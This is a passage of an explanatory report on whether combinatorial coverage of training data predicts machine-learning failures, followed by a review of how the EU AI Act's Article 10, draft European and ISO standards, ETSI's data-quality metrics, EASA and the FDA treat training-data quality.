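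|Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|,

where Tₜ \ Sₜ contains the combinations that occur in T but not in S. Zero means that the training data contain every combination in T. Someone still has to choose the attributes.

Here is an example with three attributes for the yard camera:

| Image | Light | Weather | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Day | Dry | Near |
| Training 2 | Day | Rain | Far |
| Training 3 | Night | Dry | Far |
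| Use 1 | Day | Dry | Far |
| Use 2 | Night | Rain | Far |

The two images from use contain six different pairs of values. Only one pair, night with rain, is absent from training, so the measure is 1/6, or 17 percent. For single values it is 0, because each value also occurs in training. For combinations of all three values it is 100 percent. In the other direction, the measure for pairs is 44 percent, because four of the nine pairs in the training images are absent from use.

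### Aircraft in two halves of California

The team tried the measure on 32,000 small satellite images from Kaggle, a quarter of which show an aircraft. The only metadata was the location, so they calculated twelve attributes from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. They divided each attribute into three bins and paired each bin with each of the two labels, which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

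| | Trained on the south, used in the north | Trained on the north, used in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs in the training data | 60 | 67 |
| Pairs in use that training lacked | 8 of 67 (12%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| Accuracy | Fell from 98% to 92.19% | No drop |

The model trained on more images transferred worse, which Kuhn calls backwards in *Assured Autonomy*. Data set size therefore can't explain the result, and the measure did predict its direction correctly. But this is a single comparison between two regions, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

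Images with missing pairs also contain few of the errors. *ATTL* (Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports that fewer than 100 northern images contained a missing pair. At 92.19 percent accuracy, the model made about 847 errors in the north, roughly 630 more than it would have made at 98 percent. More than four fifths of these extra errors must therefore be in images whose pairs all occurred in training.

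Of the eight missing pairs listed in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020), four concern aircraft in dark images and four concern aircraft in images with a high variance in colour or luminance. Red, green, blue and luminance tend to rise and fall together, so the 12 percent is partly the same gap counted several times.

Ahamed and colleagues then added northern images containing combinations of three to five attributes that were missing from the training data. For comparison, they instead added equal numbers of randomly chosen northern images. Each figure is the average of three models.

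| Images added | Accuracy, targeted | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 240 | 95.14% | 94.41% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 758 | 96.49% | 95.36% |
| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

The targeted images raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points more than random ones. This comparison controls for the size of the training set, but the test sets differ, as Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge. They removed the added images from the test set, so the models given targeted images were never tested on those supposedly difficult images, while the models given random images were tested on most of them. With 879 images, this difference alone could produce the whole advantage if the models given random images misclassified about 14 percent of the targeted images left in their test set. Their average error rate was 3.85 percent, so a rate of 14 percent on the difficult images is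 quite possible.

### Errors where nothing was missing

Cody, Lanus and colleagues tested the link more directly in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and rotated the test images. They described each image by four attributes, which were the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and the image's region on a map that a second network had learned. An image counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of attribute values was absent from the training data.

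| Rotation | Uncovered images out of 10,000 | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

At all six angles tested, the network misread a larger share of uncovered images than of covered ones, by 12 to 31 percentage points. A missing pair therefore indicated a higher risk of error, but coverage did not ensure good performance. The network misread 79 percent of covered images at 90 degrees, and even at 15 degrees more than nine in ten of its errors were on covered images.

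The result depended on one attribute, the learned map. Without it, coverage did not correlate with error, because rotating a digit hardly changes its darkness or its loops. Even with the map, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training data stayed between 5 and 10 percent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell.

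Filling the gaps didn't reliably help either. When Cody and colleagues mixed uncovered images into a random sample for further training, the network learned less from each image and reached a lower maximum accuracy. Sampling from the whole regions around those images worked better.

### One example or many

Like bin coverage, the set difference does not measure how often a combination occurs, although a model usually needs repeated examples to learn a combination. If wet nights appear in one training image in 10,000 but in one image in ten during use, the set difference for the pair "wet" and "night" is still zero. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) therefore proposed comparing how often each combination occurs in the two datasets.

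Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of uneven frequencies on several classical machine-learning algorithms, using one open data set. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose when the frequencies became more uneven. Standard estimates of attribute importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it. In this pilot study, an engineer could not have predicted from unevenness alone whether a model would get worse.

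### Correlations after allowing for size

Larger data sets usually contain more combinations and also produce better models. Coverage and accuracy can therefore rise together even if coverage has no effect of its own. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) shows this in a method that predicts failures of robot-control models. The predictor's AUC rose by about 0.10 as its data grew from 10 to 200 recorded robot movements, and coverage generally rose too. After controlling for the amount of data, the researchers found no evidence that coverage explained the improvement.

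The size of the groups being compared can create a similar illusion. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) separated correct from incorrect predictions on six data sets and measured how many training combinations were absent from each group. They found a difference in nearly every case and concluded that the measure can anticipate errors. But on their rice data, a model with 92 percent accuracy gets about 701 test cases right and 61 wrong. The group of 61 would be missing more combinations than the group of 701 even if the errors were random. This would also help explain why the difference grew with accuracy, since a more accurate model makes fewer errors. Comparing the errors with random groups of 61 correct cases would remove the problem.

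*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) used a single model for the whole comparison, so the amount of training data could not affect the result. The team trained a route planner for cars on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. Each scene's score was its coverage in the training data multiplied by one minus its complexity. For instance, a scene type with half the desired number of examples and a complexity of 0.2 scored 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The score's correlations with four measures of planning error ranged from −0.103 to −0.087. These correlations were statistically significant, but the score accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in error. Some of that may come from complexity rather than coverage, because the score combines the two.

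*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) reports limited correlations between AUC and most measures of a data set's own diversity, using chest X-rays and artificial digits. Correlations were higher for measures of semantic diversity and for one measure that compares the images with a reference set.

The clearest positive result comes from predicting radio signal strength. *Radiomap Blind Prediction under Incomplete Observation* (2026) selected 17,600 training samples in four ways and evaluated the resulting models on the same test set. The four models had similar training errors, between 3.02 and 3.40 decibels, but their test errors differed substantially with the choice of training conditions. Covering the right environments mattered more than covering the right configurations, and sampling the covered conditions more densely brought a smaller benefit.

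### Why a correlation may be weak

The measure may use the wrong attributes, as it did when fog was left off the railway list and the learned map was left out of the digit study. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in a talk also called *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, looked for the attributes that matter by leaving parts of their range out of the training data for an aircraft detector. Gaps in the type of landscape (p = 0.0002), the hour of day (0.0012) and the image resolution (0.022) affected a combined score for missed aircraft and false alarms. A gap in the viewing angle had no detectable effect (0.37). A coverage measure that counts all four equally will therefore include gaps that hardly matter. The p-values measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effects.

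Alternatively, the model may generalise across the gap, as SMIRK's detector did with children. IQT's *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2 Dataset Size Requirements and Geographic Insights* reports that, for most types of aircraft, its detector was only marginally better at locations in its training data, though it was much better for a few, such as the Xian H-6 bomber. In a similar example from Braat and colleagues, their planner correctly stayed behind a stationary vehicle in a scene with a low score.

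A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to coverage, such as wrong labels, sensor noise or an image that contains too little information. These can hide a real effect of coverage, or make coverage correlate with failure when it has no effect. In *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), every test view outside the covered range also had a camera elevation that no nearby training view had, so the researchers could not separate the effects of coverage and elevation.

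### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

To test which explanation applies to fog on railway tracks, a team could train three models on 10,000 images each. The first model trains only on clear images. The team replaces 1,000 of these with foggy images for the second model, and with new clear images for the third. It then tests all three models on images of the same stretches of track in clear weather and in real fog. The third model shows whether new images help even if they contain no fog.

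| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The first model does worse in fog, and only the foggy images fix this | The gap caused the failure |
| The first model does equally well in fog and clear weather | The model generalises across the gap |
| All three models do equally badly in fog | Another cause, such as tracks that the camera cannot see |
| Many errors remain, but they are no more common in fog | The measure may lack the attribute that matters |

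In the last case, the team can search the errors for a hidden subgroup, as the radiologist did with chest drains. Suppose most of the errors occur when the sun is low. The team then records the sun's height as a new attribute and checks whether it predicts errors on new images. The old images would be a poor test, because the team chose the attribute to fit them. If the sun's height predicts errors on the new images, the team can repeat the experiment with low sun in place of fog.

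The test has to be large enough to show a difference. If the model misses the track in 10 percent of clear images and 15 percent of foggy ones, the team needs about 700 independent images of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The team also has to train each model several times, because training is partly random. When Ahamed and colleagues trained three models with the same 150 targeted images, the accuracies differed by up to 0.38 percentage points, almost four times the average advantage of targeted images over random ones.

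## What the EU AI Act and aviation rules ask of training data

Even with a measure that reliably predicted failures, regulators would have to decide how good a data set must be before a company may sell the product. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for training, validation and test data, but it gives no numerical thresholds and does not apply directly to aircraft or cars.

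### Whom Article 10 binds, and from when

Article 10 binds providers of high-risk AI systems, mostly the companies that develop them and sell them under their own names. A system can be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit assessment or the safe operation of an electricity supply. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must check under a product law listed in Annex I.

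Article 10 applies to products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I. Aircraft and cars come under Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly, so the requirements have to come from the laws specific to those products.

The EU has amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems and move machinery from Section A to Section B (official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the National Law Review (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

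| System | Where the Act lists it | Does Article 10 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety software for an electricity supply | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Software that reads chest X-rays | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028, if device law requires an outside check |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
| Emergency braking in a car | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
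| Pedestrian detection on a forklift | Annex I, Section B since July 2026 | No longer directly |

Systems already on the market get more time. A chest X-ray model sold before 2 August 2028 comes under Article 10 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

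Medical-device makers may also have fewer duties in future than the Act now gives them. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the laws in Section A already protect people at least as well as the Act does, and it can limit several of the Act's requirements there, including Article 10.

The Act requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information the providers need, but it exempts suppliers of free and open-source components. If a free data set counts as such a component, the person who uploaded the stroke data to Kaggle would not have to explain it to a device company, and the company would have to establish for itself where the data came from.

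### What the clauses leave open

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current wording of the AI Act's data requirements. Paragraph 1 applies the article's quality criteria to every high-risk system that learns from data. Paragraph 2 requires data governance practices that suit the system's purpose and lists eight subjects they must cover.

| Point | Subject | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
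| (a) | Design choices | Which choices are relevant |
| (b) | How the data were collected and where they come from | Whether a download page is enough of an origin |
| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | How many labels someone has to check |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | Who has to test the assumptions |
| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | How much data is enough |
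| (f) | Biases likely to affect health, safety or rights | Which groups to compare |
| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | How much bias may remain |
| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | What evidence shows that no gap remains |

Point (d) applies well to the pneumonia data because the hospitals used different labeling rules. A provider that had written down "this label means that a radiologist diagnosed pneumonia" could have checked that statement against each hospital's rule.

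Paragraph 2 regulates practices, so a provider could address all eight subjects and still train on poor data. Paragraph 3 regulates the data sets themselves, which must be relevant to the system's purpose and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and free of errors, but only "to the best extent possible".

The word "sufficiently" leaves open what the data should represent. The balanced set for the yard camera had about ten times as many images of the rarest conditions as the realistic one. A provider could defend either set under paragraph 3, which requires only "appropriate statistical properties".

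The Commission's 2021 proposal required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, without qualification. Almost no large data set could have met that requirement. The Commission's online summary of Article 10 still omits the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", though it is marked as not binding.

The second qualification raises the question of cost. Carefully relabelling KITTI's pedestrians was possible but took about five times as much work per box as ordinary labelling, and Article 10 does not specify whether a provider may reject such work as too expensive. The requirements clearly cover labels, because Recital 67 in the Act's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, applies the same demands to them.

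Paragraph 3 also allows data sets to meet the criteria in combination. SMIRK's developers could have relied on this rule, because their data included every type of pedestrian in the ODD only when all three sets were combined. If "combination" can mean training and test data together, SMIRK's data would satisfy Article 10 despite the fault.

Article 10 does not mention independence. The Act's definition of testing data refers to an "independent evaluation" of the system, but no clause forbids putting images of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

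Paragraph 4 requires data sets to take account of the place and setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. The Act does not cover cars or apply in Boston, but a similar rule that did would affect a route planner trained in Singapore and sold in Boston. If a system does not learn from data, paragraph 6 applies the duties only to the data used to test it.

The amendment deleted paragraph 5 and moved its content to a new Article 4a. The article lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. A developer may need that permission to check whether a diagnostic model works equally well for different ethnic groups. The article also sets conditions for securing and deleting the data, and it extends a similar permission to other AI systems.

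### The unfinished standard for data sets

Harmonised standards are supposed to answer many of these open questions. They are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC began work on prEN 18284, the standard meant for Article 10, in September 2024. According to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the standard will define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed it and a separate standard on bias as under development.

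James Davenport, who leads the drafting group, outlined the June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). The draft covers a data set from planning through collection, annotation and release to retirement, with sections on poisoned data and poisoned annotations. It also covers the "semantic independence of testing data", which could fill the gap in Article 10. The group was not working on the permission to use sensitive data, partly because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

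Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act to have its reference published in the Official Journal. EN 18286 covers a company's quality management system. A manufacturer can use it to organise who approves a data set, but not to determine whether the data set is good enough.

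Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer of a high-risk product can use that option only if harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications cover all the technical requirements, including Article 10. While the data standard is missing, the manufacturer can therefore use it only if the Commission's specifications cover Article 10.

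To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on AI standards that pass their public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, so a standard may be published with a badly defined metric that an engineer has already pointed out. As a safeguard, the Commission checks each requested draft before the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, thinks outsiders still see too little of the process. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records her request of 27 November for more transparency.

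### From words to procedures: ISO/IEC 5259

Companies can already use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series. Part 2 contains a data quality model, measures and guidance on reporting, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024). Part 3 covers data quality management but deliberately leaves out detailed processes and metrics, as Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) notes. Part 4 describes the process from acquiring data to labelling, evaluating and using them. BSI's *Artificial intelligence. Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* adds that this part covers reinforcement learning.

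For the yard camera, a team could choose a measure of label accuracy from Part 2, use Part 3 to decide who is responsible for it, and organise the labelling according to Part 4. The team would still have to decide how accurate the labels must be.

Chinese experts led the drafting of Part 4. In November 2026, China's National Data Administration said that European bodies had adopted it and that it had become an important reference for AI compliance checks in more than 30 European countries (Yicai, *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考*, 2026). Adoption as a European standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with Article 10.

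### ETSI's 18 metrics, and one worked through

*Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from the telecommunications standards body ETSI, goes into more detail. It defines 18 metrics, most of them with formulas, and tries them out on two public data sets. It is a non-binding technical report, and ETSI recommends turning it into a formal specification with standard test methods.

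One of the metrics is label quality:

label quality = labels that match the experts' labels / labels assessed

ETSI's example has ten boxes from driving images. A label is correct if it gives the experts' class and its box overlaps the reference box by at least 0.9. One car is labeled "truck", one truck is labeled "bus", and one pedestrian's box overlaps by 0.88. The other seven are correct, so the score is 70 percent.

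The two mistakes about vehicles would hardly affect an emergency brake for pedestrians. Three of the ten labels are for pedestrians, and two of those (67 percent) are correct. If an overlap of 0.85 is enough for the brake, all three are correct and the score is 100 percent. The sample is far too small for a real audit, because 7 correct labels out of 10 are compatible with a true share of correct labels from about 40 to 89 percent.

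More seriously, the formula counts only labels that exist. If labellers drew perfect boxes around everyone nearby and none around anyone in the distance, the data set would score 100 percent.

ETSI's two larger tests used 20,631 rows of simulated aircraft-engine data from NASA and 32,561 records from the 1994 US census. These are some of the results:

| Data | Metric | Result | What ETSI checked |
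|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Accuracy | 100% | Whether 192 readings from one sensor in one engine lay within three standard deviations of their own mean |
| Engines | Traceability | 75% | Whether the documentation covered four items (the units were unclear) |
| Census | Completeness | 99.1% | How many fields were filled in |
| Census | Coverage | 100% | Whether all five racial categories occurred |
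| Census | Label quality | 100% | Whether 153 people with large capital gains had the label for a high income |
| Census | Representation bias | 0.36 | The share of high earners among women, divided by the share among men |

The accuracy check takes its limits from the readings themselves, so a sensor that always read too low would pass it. ETSI's report also gives the expected range for this temperature as 640 to 645 degrees, in Celsius in one place and in Rankine in another. A reading of 642 degrees Rankine is about 84 degrees Celsius. The score of 100 percent therefore did not depend on having the right unit.

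The label quality score of 100 percent is based on a rule that applies to 0.5 percent of the census records. The ratio of 0.36 is well below 0.8, the level ETSI gives as a common warning sign, but it does not measure representation in the ordinary sense. Women make up only 33 percent of the records, but the ratio would be the same if they made up 1 percent or 50 percent, as long as the same share of them were high earners.

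The metrics' names can also be misleading. ETSI's completeness metric measures whether fields are empty, so yard images with full records would score 100 percent even if none were taken at night. Its coverage metric is closer to what Article 10 seems to mean by "complete". None of the 18 metrics tests whether test data are independent of training data or detects misleading correlations such as the one involving the chest drain.

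*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the project also produced an open-source tool that scores any data set against the 18 metrics. ETSI found, however, that many of the metrics require information from outside the data set, such as a known correct value or a log of arrival times.

### Aviation's own route

Article 10 affects aircraft indirectly. The Act amends the product laws in Section B so that the Commission must consider the requirements for high-risk systems when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. The Commission can therefore adapt Article 10 to aviation instead of copying it.

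EASA began with its concept paper, whose data objectives the VerticalCAS studies tried to meet. Between 2022 and 2024, the MLEAP project looked for methods that developers could use to meet such objectives. It studied the completeness and representativeness of data and the generalisation and robustness of models. It found that assessing completeness takes several methods and much expert judgement, which is one reason to doubt that a single coverage figure could serve as a pass mark.

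In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal contains specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable means of meeting them. EASA lets companies use other means if they can show that these work equally well. The proposal is general, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to connect it to the rules for particular fields of aviation.

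The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been developing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to define an engineering process for machine learning. It is meant to give manufacturers and authorities an agreed way to show that a development process was sound, as DO-178C does for conventional aircraft software.

By December 2026, EASA had published the concept paper, the MLEAP results and NPA 2025-07, and none of these is binding. A company that wants approval for a neural network still has to agree with EASA on what evidence to provide about its data.

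Cars follow the same legal pattern through the EU's type-approval laws. For data sets, manufacturers can turn to ISO/PAS 8800, which is voluntary.

### The American approach to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses on the individual product. Its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that a manufacturer applying to sell one describe how it collected and labelled the data, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how it kept test data separate from development data. The FDA also wants results for relevant subgroups, but someone has to identify those subgroups first, as with the chest drains.

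The guidance is not binding and sets no general pass mark for data. It also warns about the word "validation". The FDA uses the word for confirming that a finished device meets its users' needs, while the AI Act uses it for tuning a model. A company that sends the same report to the FDA and EU authorities could therefore seem to have tested its device on tuning data.

The FDA's rules on retraining are clearer than the amended AI Act's rules for older systems. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, including the data and tests it will use for each. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

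### Numerical limits or a justified argument

None of these regulators says what share of labels may be wrong or how many combinations of conditions may be missing, though some engineers would like them to. The practitioners whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed complained about instructions too vague to check, and with a fixed limit, a small company would know when its work is finished. Diego Lopez, who chairs ETSI's data committee, told Markovic that standard metrics give "a common language for assessing data quality".

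A developer who sets the limits can also relax them. SMIRK passed one test only because its results table used a looser limit than the one in its requirement. A limit set by a regulator would have been harder to change.

The objection to a pass mark is that the right number depends on the use. For example, the same percentage limit on corrupt text can protect a small language model from a backdoor but not a large one. A pass mark also encourages people to raise the score in the easiest way, such as by widening the bins in a coverage count. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, ties data quality to the purpose of the processing and says organisations must measure the quality of the results as well as the inputs. ETSI reached a similar view after testing its own formulas, and calls assessment "a context-aware discipline".

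The case against universal limits is stronger, but it does not justify leaving everything to the developer. A standard could require developers to derive each limit from a hazard, record it before they measure anything, and report the uncertainty. Whatever the product, a provider that claims to have missed fewer than 1 percent of pedestrians in each light condition would then have to check enough pedestrians in each condition to support that claim. EASA's advice to set the requirements before choosing a statistical test is consistent with this approach.

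Such a procedure still needs an assessor who can tell a good derivation from a poor one. SMIRK's 93 percent came from an illustrative example, which would have passed a check that only required some justification to be written down. However, a few limits could be universal. For example, a standard could prohibit any patient from appearing in both the training and test data of a diagnostic model, since no such model needs that overlap.
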